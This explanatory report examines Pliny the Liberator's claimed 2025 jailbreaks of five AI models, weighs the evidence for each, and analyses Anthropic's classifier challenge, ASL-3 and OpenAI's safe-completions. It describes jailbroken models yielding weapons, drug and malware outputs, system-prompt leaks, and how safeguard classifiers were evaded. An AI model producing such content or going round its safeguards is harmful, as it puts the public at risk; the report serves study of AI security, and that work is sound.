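# Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks of AI models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5

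## Who is Pliny the Liberator, and what is a jailbreak?

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous person who announces jailbreaks of AI models on the social network X. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. The models in this report are large language models, which generate text in reply to a user's input and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pliny's announcements often come within hours of a model's release. In 2025 they covered DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, Claude 4 from Anthropic, and gpt-oss and GPT-5 from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Grok 3, Claude 4 and GPT-5 were released as closed models, which people can use only through the developer's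 or a partner's service, where the company can monitor use and cut it off.

### From a Discord server to the TIME list

Pliny started jailbreaking in 2023, but accounts of the month conflict. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Pliny by direct message in 2024, says Pliny's community on the chat platform Discord launched in May 2023. In the interview, Pliny reported starting "about 9 months ago", which would be August 2023 at the earliest, and having jailbroken nothing before then. By Pliny's account, the community was at first a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other games of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Pliny then went by "Pliny the Prompter", after Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died in the eruption of Vesuvius.

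Pliny drew wider attention with GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a text that any user could paste into ChatGPT to get past its restrictions. VentureBeat's examples of what it unlocked were fairly mild: explicit song lyrics and attempts at a diagnosis from X-ray images. The site also reported that OpenAI patched the workaround. That is hard to reconcile with Pliny's statement in the interview that they knew of no jailbreak of theirs that a developer had "ever been fully" able to close. Pliny said that when people reported that one had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would bring it back.

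Later that month Pliny released "Godmode", a custom GPT with a jailbreak built in. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and shares with others, so visitors to Godmode didn't have to paste in a jailbreak prompt. OpenAI took it down, and a spokesperson told the news site Futurism that the company had acted over a violation of its policies. The removal required no change to GPT-4o itself, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI had fixed the underlying weakness.

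Pliny gave several motives in the VentureBeat interview, starting with a personal one: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Pliny also wanted people to see what current models can do and to conclude that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors", and saw ordinary uses for jailbreaks in humor, songs, and medical or financial analysis. The most speculative motive was that taking the "chains" off AI might lower the odds of a far-future conflict between humans and a sentient AI.

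Pliny said that AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed", and that paid contract work at the time included some red teaming. Pliny is the only source for the companies' reaction. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025), published on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, later named Pliny among the recipients of the firm's third batch of Open Source AI Grants, for "researching AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". The firm takes no stake in return for these grants. Secondary press accounts, including an explainer by the news site Decrypt, mention a grant from Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, and short contract work for OpenAI. It is unclear whether Andreessen's grant and the firm's award are the same money.

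In September 2025 TIME (2025) put Pliny on its third annual list of the most influential people in AI, with the description "digital jailbreaker". TIME says Pliny has more than 100,000 followers on X and works out jailbreaking approaches with others on Discord. The same list includes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who had decided that May that Claude 4 needed stricter protections than earlier models. Neither TIME's entry on Pliny nor the grant announcement reports a test of any particular jailbreak.

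In the 2024 interview, Pliny reported receiving a fair number of warnings from AI companies but no bans. OpenAI later banned Pliny's account, then reinstated it.

### What stands between a request and a harmful answer

A ban is the outermost of several protections, and the innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. During development, the company trains the model on examples of such requests until it usually declines them. This changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The result is a strong tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics for the software to check. A request in an unfamiliar enough form can fall outside what the training covered, and most jailbreaks exploit this.

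A developer can add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. This makes jailbreaking harder, because the jailbreaker has to get the main model to produce forbidden text and also get that text past the classifiers. Pliny told VentureBeat that the hardest systems were those with restricted inputs, such as voice only, and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. Pliny gave DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot as examples of such filtering. GPT-4o was among the easiest systems to jailbreak.

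A filter can also detect a prohibited request without preventing the model from answering it. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, reproduced one ChatGPT jailbreak in its own tests. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, with a notice that the prompt violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row.

The remaining layer is the account. A company that hosts its own model can look for patterns of misuse and block the users responsible. OpenAI says it deactivates accounts for violations of its usage policies or terms of service, and lists violence, scams and child exploitation among the common reasons. This layer mostly works after misuse has occurred. It also requires an account, and one variant of the jailbreak that CERT/CC tested worked without a login.

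Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with a model's public weights, and anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove it with further training. Safeguard classifiers are separate software, so a person running a private copy can leave them out, though a business that hosts the model for customers may add its own. The developer cannot monitor accounts on a private copy because it sees neither the user nor the conversation. It can publish an improved version but cannot recall the old one. A user may therefore learn little from a model's name about the safeguards in place. For example, the DeepSeek filter that Pliny found so troublesome in 2024 was part of a hosted service, and a downloaded DeepSeek model does not include such a filter.

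### Jailbreaks, leaks and break-ins

Pliny also posts leaked system prompts, which are easy to confuse with jailbreaks. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which the service supplies along with each user's messages. Leaking one means getting the model to print it. The text can reveal how a company has set up its product, and it may help someone design a jailbreak. But a model can print its entire system prompt and still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and many jailbreaks work without anyone having seen the system prompt. Early on, members of Pliny's Discord community practiced leaking the system prompts of other users' custom GPTs.

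A jailbreaker types into the same text box as every other user. Neither a jailbreak nor a leak is a breach of a company's servers. In a breach, an intruder gets around access controls and reaches things no customer should, such as other people's conversations, billing records, or the parameters of a closed model. TIME calls Pliny a "hacker", which is common usage, but readers who take the word to mean someone who breaks into servers will misread most of what Pliny has announced.

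### What a screenshot can establish

Pliny typically announces a jailbreak by declaring the model liberated in a post on X, with screenshots of forbidden requests and the model's replies. Sometimes Pliny includes the input itself, as with GPT-4o. Genuine screenshots show that the model produced a forbidden output at least once, which matters when a developer has said or implied that this cannot happen. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the surest check is for someone else to repeat the result, as CERT/CC did with the ChatGPT jailbreak it tested.

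A screenshot of a successful jailbreak doesn't show how often the method works. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input may produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. If a method succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at only 2 percent, someone who tries a hundred times has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Pliny's remark about needing "a few retries" suggests that repeated attempts are a normal part of the work.

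Researchers measure how often a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which a model gives the forbidden output. Researchers at the technology company Cisco, for example, recently asked major chatbots questions about biological weapons. They got past the safety filters within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88 percent, and no model resisted fully, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). This lends some support to Pliny's general view that guardrails are breakable, but it does not show how reliable a particular jailbreak from 2025 was.

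It is also hard to tell from a screenshot how broadly a jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a class of forbidden requests. To demonstrate one, a tester has to keep the method fixed and vary the questions. In 2024 Pliny named a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Opus as a favorite, partly for "how universal" it was. A few striking examples would fit that description, but they would look much the same if Pliny had reworked the method for each question. The distinction between one universal method and several separate ones was central to Anthropic's public challenge in 2025.

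A model that has stopped refusing can still give a wrong answer, and a confidently worded recipe with a missing step or an invented quantity looks convincing to anyone who is not a chemist. Even a correct answer may add little to what a determined person could find in a library. To learn whether an answer would help someone cause harm, researchers have to compare what people can do with and without the model's help, and a post on X contains no such comparison. The word "jailbreak" also covers outputs of very different severity, including both explicit lyrics that the developer set the model to refuse and a working method for obtaining a pathogen.

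### The argument over publishing

Pliny defends publishing jailbreaks on the grounds that "offense is the best defense". In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny argued that responsible red teaming offers the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them before they get out of hand, and described publicly disclosing jailbreak techniques as a service to the companies, "helping do their job for them". Unlike a private report, publication also lets customers and regulators learn of the weakness when the developer does, which makes it harder for the developer to overstate a safeguard's strength.

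Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, makes a different argument that lends this some support. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that he called red teaming as companies now practice it "B.S.", arguing that a small team, whether at Microsoft, Stanford or a government institute, will always miss some use or edge case. If he is right, outsiders will keep finding what insiders overlooked. But Cattell recommends cooperation, through programs like those in ordinary cybersecurity that let people disclose, share and fix flaws.

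The case against the way Pliny releases jailbreaks is that people with bad intentions get them as early as engineers do. According to VentureBeat, anyone could copy the GPT-4o text and use it until OpenAI closed the gap. CERT/CC says a jailbreak of the kind it tested lets an attacker use ChatGPT to get instructions for making weapons or drugs. Security researchers customarily tell the vendor first and publish once there has been time for a repair. In Pliny's defense, that route barely existed for AI. Goldman wrote in February 2025 that there was no way to report flaws in a model's unexpected behavior, and no public database of them.

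Pliny's argument from patching has its own weak point. It assumes that developers can use a published jailbreak to make their models safer, but Pliny also thinks guardrails are nearly futile, would like developers to remove them, and takes some pride in jailbreaks that survive attempted fixes. If the fixes don't hold, publishing a jailbreak still shows the public how weak the safeguards are, but it no longer makes the model safer, and the method stays in circulation. The objection about timing also loses some force, since waiting for a fix that never works would only postpone the problem. Much therefore depends on how harmful the unlocked answers are, which the screenshots don't establish.

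Platforms that carry jailbreak material have become less tolerant of it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December 2025 that Reddit had banned a forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks, citing its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. Pliny noticed that X's new terms of service, in force from January 15, 2026, expressly forbid "jailbreaking".

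## How soon did each jailbreak come, and what documents it?

No jailbreak from 2025 is as well documented as the 2024 jailbreak of GPT-4o, for which VentureBeat recorded clock times for both the launch and Pliny's post, about four hours apart. Most of the evidence for 2025 consists of posts on X that other people quoted or embedded. Many of the quotations come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes long reviews of new models online under the name thezvi. He covered Grok 3 in *Go Grok Yourself* (2025) and Claude 4 in *Claude 4 You* (2025), and also wrote about GPT-5. The main press account of the DeepSeek-R1 jailbreak is Laptop Mag's *DeepSeek jailbreakers are tricking the chatbot into bad-mouthing the Chinese government* (2025). Decrypt reported on the gpt-oss jailbreak, and the technology site Dataconomy later published *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025).

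| Model | Release in 2025 | Pliny's first claim | Outputs | Who reported the claim | Independent confirmation of that claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20 | Exact date unknown, probably within about a week of release | Unclear | Laptop Mag | Uncertain: the reporter got one jailbreak to work, but it may not be Pliny's |
| Grok 3 | February 17 | Undated, probably February 18 | Ricin recipe, thermite instructions, guide to hacking Starlink satellites, obscene song lyrics | Mowshowitz | None reported |
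| Claude 4 | May 22 | Release day, according to Mowshowitz; wording unknown | "Basic stuff", not specified | Mowshowitz | None reported |
| gpt-oss | August 5 | Late on August 5 (Decrypt); the post carries the date August 6 | Methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, VX nerve agent, malware | Decrypt, Gülen | None reported |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | Release day, by Mowshowitz's account; August 8 in Pliny's own words | Malware | Mowshowitz | None reported |

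### DeepSeek-R1: a week of successes, but no first day

Laptop Mag's reporter wrote that Pliny had been posting successes "over the past week". The latest post in the article is from January 27, so that week began no earlier than January 20, the day R1 was released. Pliny could have jailbroken R1 that day, but the article doesn't include proof.

The article also embeds a January 20 post by Pliny, but that post concerns an earlier model and so doesn't supply the missing evidence. In it, Pliny mentions the "last R1 release", presumably the preview version DeepSeek had offered the previous November, and recalls having turned an AI agent into an automated red teamer. The post opens with "oh and ICYMI" (in case you missed it), so it may have followed another post that announced a jailbreak of the new model, but Laptop Mag didn't reproduce one.

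Two other sources bear on the date but don't settle it. *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), a very long review Mowshowitz wrote within days of the release, doesn't mention a jailbreak by Pliny. The omission is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model, because Mowshowitz considers it trivial to strip the safety training from any model with public weights. On January 21, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, posted that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours, as quoted in *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours* (apurvns), a personal blog post. The timing suggests a link to R1, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention DeepSeek.

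Laptop Mag's reporter tried some jailbreaks, which most of the later coverage did not do. One from Reddit, meant to get R1 to criticize the Chinese government, failed when the reporter asked about Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs. A fictional framing worked, and produced what the reporter could "only assume" was a detailed recipe for methamphetamine. The article mentions this second jailbreak while discussing Pliny's but doesn't attribute it to Pliny, so the test confirms that a jailbreak of R1, not necessarily Pliny's, worked in late January. *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* (TripleHelix, 2025), a post on a security forum, reports that several research teams had also broken the model by the end of the month, and that methods other developers had long since patched still worked on it.

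### Grok 3: an old prompt on the first query

Pliny's announcement of the Grok 3 jailbreak survives because Mowshowitz copied it into a review, under the heading "The Inevitable Pliny". In it, Pliny declared xAI "PWNED" and Grok 3 "LIBERATED", and wrote that the "guardrails folded to an old prompt on the first query". If that is accurate, Pliny didn't need a new method or repeated attempts, and the time between release and jailbreak mostly reflects when Pliny got access.

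The copy of Pliny's Grok 3 jailbreak announcement has no date, but the announcement probably came within a day or so of the launch. xAI presented the model on the evening of February 17 in California. Pliny also posted Grok 3's system prompt, which gives the current date as February 18. Mowshowitz's review quotes both posts and includes an answer from Grok dated February 19.

Pliny documented the leak of Grok 3's system prompt better than the jailbreak. Pliny reported getting the same text in several fresh chats with different techniques, which makes it unlikely that Grok made it up. The jailbreak announcement describes no comparable check. xAI later said that a line in the system prompt told Grok not to reveal its instructions because the model would otherwise bring them up too often. This explanation is the closest xAI came to confirming anything Pliny posted about Grok 3, and it concerns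 only the leak.

A few days later, people other than Pliny were also reporting that Grok could be jailbroken. *Grok Grok* (Mowshowitz, 2025) called the model "trivial to fully jailbreak" and told readers "You don't need to be Pliny". Daily Dot (2025) collected examples from other users. One posted on February 22 that Grok had explained how to make several drugs and then nerve gas, before inventing and naming a new chemical weapon. Nobody reported checking whether the invented weapon would work. Linus Ekenstam, a critic of the model, said it had supplied hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons and a list of suppliers. He and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to have material taken down or the model temporarily switched off.

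Daily Dot didn't name Pliny, and some of these users may have just asked, without using a jailbreak. If so, their examples show that xAI had trained Grok 3 to refuse very little, which makes Pliny's success more believable but less of an achievement. No one can compare the outputs with xAI's own account of its safeguards, because the company released Grok 3 without a model card and, in Mowshowitz's words, left outsiders "totally in the dark" on safety. Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for later patching some of the holes, but noted that other fixes were so narrow that a slightly different question got around them.

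### Claude 4: one sentence from Mowshowitz

The Claude 4 jailbreak is the least documented of the five. Mowshowitz wrote that if Pliny wants to jailbreak a system under ASL-3, the stricter protections Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, it will happen, and that it "already happened on day one, at least for the basic stuff". His review doesn't quote Pliny's announcement, give a time of day or list any outputs. It does credit Pliny for the new models' system prompt, so Pliny was working on them.

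How much the jailbreak shows about ASL-3 depends on what "basic stuff" means. ASL-3 protections target a narrow set of requests about weapons of mass destruction, so a recipe for an ordinary street drug would count as a jailbreak of Claude without involving most of what they are meant to block. Mowshowitz treats the day-one success as unsurprising and doesn't discuss this distinction. He reports in the same review that the research group FAR.AI got past Anthropic's safeguard classifiers in a six-hour test. That is independent evidence of a weakness in Claude Opus 4, but not of which outputs Pliny obtained.

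### gpt-oss: three dates for one evening

OpenAI released gpt-oss on Tuesday, August 5. Decrypt reported that Pliny announced the jailbreak late that day, but the copy of the post in Gülen's article is dated August 6. Time zones could explain the difference. Many websites use Coordinated Universal Time for timestamps, and in summer its midnight is 8 p.m. in New York and 5 p.m. in California, so a post made after those times on Tuesday would carry Wednesday's date. If so, Pliny announced the jailbreak on the day of release in American time.

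Gülen gives August 7 as the release date, which can't be right. That is the date of the article itself, and it would mean Pliny announced the jailbreak a day before the models came out.

Pliny's post follows the same formula as the one for Grok 3 and lists four outputs: "Meth, Molotov, VX, malware." Gülen says the screenshots showed specific instructions for each. Pliny also commented "Took some tweakin!", so this jailbreak apparently took more work than the one for Grok 3, though how much more is unknown. OpenAI had released gpt-oss in two sizes, and Pliny doesn't say in the post which one he used, or whether he used a private copy or one hosted by a company.

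OpenAI announced a $500,000 red teaming challenge along with the models, inviting researchers to report new risks. Gülen thought Pliny had probably hurt any chance of a prize by publishing the jailbreak instead of submitting it privately. Publishing also meant that the jailbreak never went before judges who could have tested it.

### GPT-5: a bet on Pliny

By August 2025 people were so confident of a jailbreak that they were betting on its timing. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, traded on whether Pliny would jailbreak GPT-5 on launch day, August 7. Mowshowitz remarked that traders somehow took several hours to reply "obviously yes", then wrote, "It actually took several hours," presumably referring to the jailbreak. He added that while he waited, it hadn't occurred to him that Pliny might be "finding this hard".

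This statement about timing comes from someone who was following closely, but the market adds little. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that such markets reward people for waiting until an outcome is almost settled and then claiming to have predicted it. If traders bet after seeing a post by Pliny, the price adds no evidence beyond the post. If they bet earlier, it reflects Pliny's reputation, which is a reasonable basis for a bet but isn't evidence about GPT-5.

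Later on launch day, Pliny posted "BEST MODEL EVER!!!!! #GPT5", which doesn't mention a jailbreak. Pliny mentioned one explicitly the next day, August 8, writing "I'm having way too much fun loading jailbroken GPT-5's into badusbs". A BadUSB is a USB device that a computer mistakes for something harmless, such as a keyboard. Pliny was plugging these into Pliny's own machine and reported that GPT-5 wrote different malware each time. The programs deleted things, changed keyboard settings and swore in robotic voices at random volumes.

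The August 8 post describes the jailbreak as already done, which fits Mowshowitz's account of a launch-day success. It doesn't say which GPT-5 model was jailbroken. OpenAI had released several, with a router that decides which one answers each question, and some resisted jailbreaks better than others. A jailbreak that worked on the fast model that handles most questions may not work on the slower reasoning model, for which OpenAI had built its strictest protections.

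### How the press handled the claims

Pliny was a minor figure in much of the coverage. Laptop Mag devoted a few paragraphs to Pliny in an article mainly about Reddit users and Chinese censorship. The Grok 3 stories also had other subjects. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* covered an instruction telling Grok to avoid sources that called Elon Musk or Donald Trump major spreaders of misinformation, and mentioned the model's apparent permissiveness about weapons of mass destruction as a contrast. After GPT-5 came out, most of the jailbreak headlines featured security companies. The United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering*, for example, centered on tests by the company SPLX, which used more than 1,000 adversarial prompts. Such a company has a product to sell, but when it publishes a number of attempts and a failure rate, it gives reporters more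 to work with than a post full of emoji does.

Pliny was the main subject only in the gpt-oss stories, and those rested on Pliny's post. Gülen's article closely follows Decrypt's and describes no test by its author, so the two amount to a single source. Gülen reports what OpenAI had said about safety before the jailbreak but quotes no response to the jailbreak itself. Laptop Mag has no comment from DeepSeek either. The developers may have stayed silent because they had nothing to dispute, or because they saw no reason to give an anonymous poster more publicity.

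Some gpt-oss headlines used the phrase "jailbreak-proof", which misrepresented OpenAI's position. According to Gülen's summary, OpenAI had said that gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its existing models, on standard tests of resistance to jailbreaks, not that it couldn't be jailbroken. Gülen's opening sentence, in which OpenAI asserts the models' "resistance to jailbreaks", is more accurate, but it still implies a contradiction that one successful jailbreak can't establish. To refute OpenAI's comparison, someone would have had to run the same attacks on both models and compare the results.

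### Does every model fall within hours?

*The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, by apurvns, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI and concludes, "Not one has held for 24 hours." Gülen writes more cautiously that Pliny had jailbroken "nearly every" major OpenAI release "within hours or days".

Whether either claim is true depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. If obscene lyrics are enough, a persistent tester with any skill will nearly always succeed, so the claim is probably true but not very informative. Under a stricter definition, such as a single method that reliably extracts correct instructions for a chemical weapon, none of Pliny's five announcements contains the evidence needed to decide.

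A screenshot of R1 criticizing the Chinese government might show a jailbreak, or only a copy of the model that had never been set to refuse. DeepSeek's own chatbot withheld answers about Tiananmen Square, but people who ran the model themselves often got them because their copies lacked the hosted service's filter. Mowshowitz quotes one user who found the downloaded version uncensored and another who got "tons of refusals" from smaller versions.

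Pliny announces successes, but there is no public log of failed attempts, of models Pliny gave up on, or of releases Pliny ignored. A list compiled from the announcements therefore can't include a model that Pliny failed to jailbreak. The same gap in the record affects the hours before the GPT-5 jailbreak, when Pliny might have been struggling, asleep or busy with something else. Mowshowitz, who follows these releases for a living, didn't consider that Pliny might be struggling. The bias toward successes is limited for the most prominent models, because so many people are watching that a long silence from Pliny would become news. It matters more for claims about "every" model.

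It is also uncertain when to start counting. xAI launched Grok 3 to a small group of users while still training it, and in a poll by Mowshowitz soon afterwards, the vast majority of respondents hadn't tried it. The time since the announcement could therefore be quite different from the time since Pliny first had access. None of the five records shows how long a jailbreak kept working. For a closed model that the developer can patch, that matters at least as much as how soon the jailbreak came.

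Pliny claimed success against gpt-oss within about a day of its release, and almost certainly did so against Grok 3 in roughly the same time. Mowshowitz is the main source for dating the Claude 4 and GPT-5 jailbreaks to launch day, and Pliny's post of August 8 also supports the GPT-5 date. For R1, the safest statement is that successes appeared within about a week of release. There is no record of anyone repeating any of these five results with Pliny's method, but other people jailbroke several of the same models, so it is unlikely that Pliny invented the results.

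Pliny has continued to claim jailbreaks quickly and with little documentation. Within hours of Grok 4.5's release on July 8, 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak with screenshots. *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* (2026), an article written days later by the security vendor Penligent, reported that nobody had independently validated the jailbreak.

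## Did the jailbreaks of Claude 4 and GPT-5 contradict what their makers had promised?

Anthropic and OpenAI each promised something narrower than a model that nobody could jailbreak, so whether a first-day jailbreak contradicts the promise depends on what the model produced and how widely the method worked. Anthropic's promise is easier to test because the company invited the public to attack a prototype of its safeguards in February 2025, more than three months before it released Claude 4.

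### Anthropic's public challenge

The prototype put safeguard classifiers around an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main source is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that the company updated as results came in. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it would allow and forbid. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many sample requests and replies, both allowed and forbidden, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one classifier on these samples to screen what users type and another to screen what the model writes. The second can cut off a reply partway through, according to a passage of the research paper that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in a blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

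Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

Human attackers can adapt, unlike a fixed set of prompts. In an earlier, invitation-only contest, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions, without finding one. Most of them targeted weaknesses in how Anthropic graded the answers rather than the classifiers themselves, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. That first version of the classifiers also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

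The public challenge ran from February 3 to February 10 and used a version of the system that needed less computing power and refused less. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the entrant had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the method for some of the other questions. The company paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

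Anthropic says 339 people took part, but the same post shows that 339 is the number who passed the first level. So the share of winners among everyone who tried was probably lower than 4 in 339.

VentureBeat reported that on the first day, a bug in the challenge's interface let some participants, including Pliny, advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything. A screenshot of a cleared level from that day therefore does not show that the classifiers failed. Anthropic did not name Pliny among the winners. It offered no prize money until the third day, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* mentions critics who saw the challenge as a way to crowdsource security work from volunteers.

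Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later estimated that every winner had needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. These figures support the company's claim that the classifiers make a universal jailbreak take a lot of time and effort, especially since an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory.

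The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's further claim that jailbroken answers are worse than those of an unguarded model. The jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected details on seven of the eight questions, but slightly more on the other. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, as Anthropic concedes.

### What ASL-3 covered

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, it applied ASL-3 only to the larger model, Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the previous standard, ASL-2, according to the company's *System Card* (2025). A jailbreak of Sonnet 4 would therefore not be evidence about ASL-3. Mowshowitz was discussing ASL-3 when he mentioned Pliny's first-day success, so he presumably meant Opus 4.

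The misuse protections in ASL-3 concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to stop the model from helping with "extended, end-to-end" work on such weapons beyond what people could already do without a language model. It said the protections were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to withhold single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to respond by updating the classifiers, which it says it can often do in one to ten days.

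Anthropic chose this focus because it expects that someone with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a weapon. The company admits that an attacker might instead get a workable plan in a short session and carry it out without further help. It says its protection against threats that need little guidance is lower.

The classifiers did not cover all four weapon types at launch. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that they were "focused exclusively on biological weapons", though it was considering an expansion. Someone who got chemical weapons information from Opus 4 on its first day had probably defeated the model's refusal training without facing a classifier built for the subject.

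Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 sometimes gives harmful replies without a jailbreak. When the company sent it tens of thousands of plainly forbidden requests with the ASL-3 protections on, about 1.2 percent of the replies were harmful. But when the company reran the biology requests, the new protections blocked every harmful reply.

So a first-day jailbreak for what Mowshowitz called "the basic stuff" contradicts the aim of Claude's refusal training, which is supposed to cover drugs, malware and much else. It doesn't contradict the ASL-3 promise unless the same method also yielded sustained help with a biological weapon, which Mowshowitz doesn't report.

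### Why the number of questions matters

A classifier that misses most of an attacker's questions could still obstruct a long project. Suppose the attacker needs answers to 20 questions, and the classifier has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

The assumption of independence fails for a universal jailbreak, because the reason it fools the classifier on one question can apply equally to the rest. In the extreme case, the method works on all 20 questions or on none, so with the same 10 percent chance of failure, the attacker gets all 20 past the classifier 90 percent of the time. The attacker can also test the method on something unimportant first and discard it if it fails.

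The 12 percent figure is also based on the assumption that a flag has consequences. If the service only blocks the question, the attacker can reword it and try again. Anthropic therefore also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for signs of a jailbreak, and pays people up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI's researchers tested Opus 4 for six hours and found a simple, repeatable way past its input screening. They also had little trouble with its output screening, according to a statement by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave that Mowshowitz quotes. This is much stronger evidence against the safeguard than a first-day post, because the testers were attacking the classifiers themselves and reused their method from one question to the next. Six hours is also far less than the 33 hours that the fastest winner had needed in February. Anthropic had warned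 of a possible gap between the challenge and the deployed system, whose classifiers were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

The FAR.AI result undercuts Anthropic's statement that universal jailbreaks had become "significantly more difficult" to develop. It is less clear that the test defeated the purpose of ASL-3, because the quoted statement about the test calls some answers "helpful" but doesn't mention any check that they were accurate or complete enough for someone to build a weapon.

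### If it can't keep a simple secret

Mowshowitz asked how a company that can't stop its model from giving out the formula for sarin could stop it from giving out the many steps behind something more dangerous. He answered that a long project gives the company more chances to notice, and that each step may take new work if no universal jailbreak exists. A jailbreak may also make the model less competent, which matters more for a hard task than for a formula. He found these arguments plausible but not reassuring. He worried that the distinctions were "not fully real" and guessed that the defenses would probably be good enough for now.

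Willison was also disappointed that Anthropic's public challenge set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point, particularly if the method gets the difficult answers and an attacker can find the rest in a textbook. Anthropic's contest did produce partial results, but the count of universal jailbreaks doesn't include them.

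The sarin argument works better against refusal training than against the classifiers. Refusal training is supposed to stop both the simple answer and the dangerous one, so failing to stop the simple one is a bad sign for the other. The classifiers at launch weren't designed to block the formula, so letting it through is poor evidence about how well they block what they were designed to catch. The critics' best support comes from tests like FAR.AI's, which covered the content the classifiers were meant to block.

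### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method it calls safe-completions, which rewards or penalizes answers according to how safe they are, instead of teaching the model only whether to comply or decline. When a question could come from either a student or an arsonist, the model can give general information and leave out the details that only the arsonist needs.

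Safe-completion training should make it less useful to disguise a bad request, because an answer can be dangerous even when the question looks harmless. A successful jailbreak is therefore direct evidence that the training had not fully achieved its aim. Pliny's malware is an example, if it worked as described. However, OpenAI had not said that safe-completions would never fail.

The company built its strongest protections around biology. It treated the slower reasoning model as potentially able to help a novice cause serious biological harm, and added conversation monitoring and bans for accounts that misuse it. Pliny's malware had nothing to do with biology, and a jailbreak alone cannot contradict a promise to monitor and ban. An outsider would have to keep extracting dangerous biological information and see how long the account lasted to test that promise.

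OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of its own red teaming in the system card, while a spokesperson said about 5,000. The spokesperson was probably counting only part of the work included in the system card's total, so both figures may be right. Both measure effort, and a reader would also need to know how many attacks succeeded.

The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable each reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail from GPT-5 within about a day of its release. A third company, SPLX, found that GPT-5 failed most of its tests without a system prompt, and that the older GPT-4o was more robust when both models had protective instructions. All three firms sell security services, but their results make it more believable that Pliny had jailbroken GPT-5, and like Pliny's they count against the training. But a Molotov cocktail is a bottle of fuel with a wick, so getting instructions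 for one is little evidence about the biological safeguards.

### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

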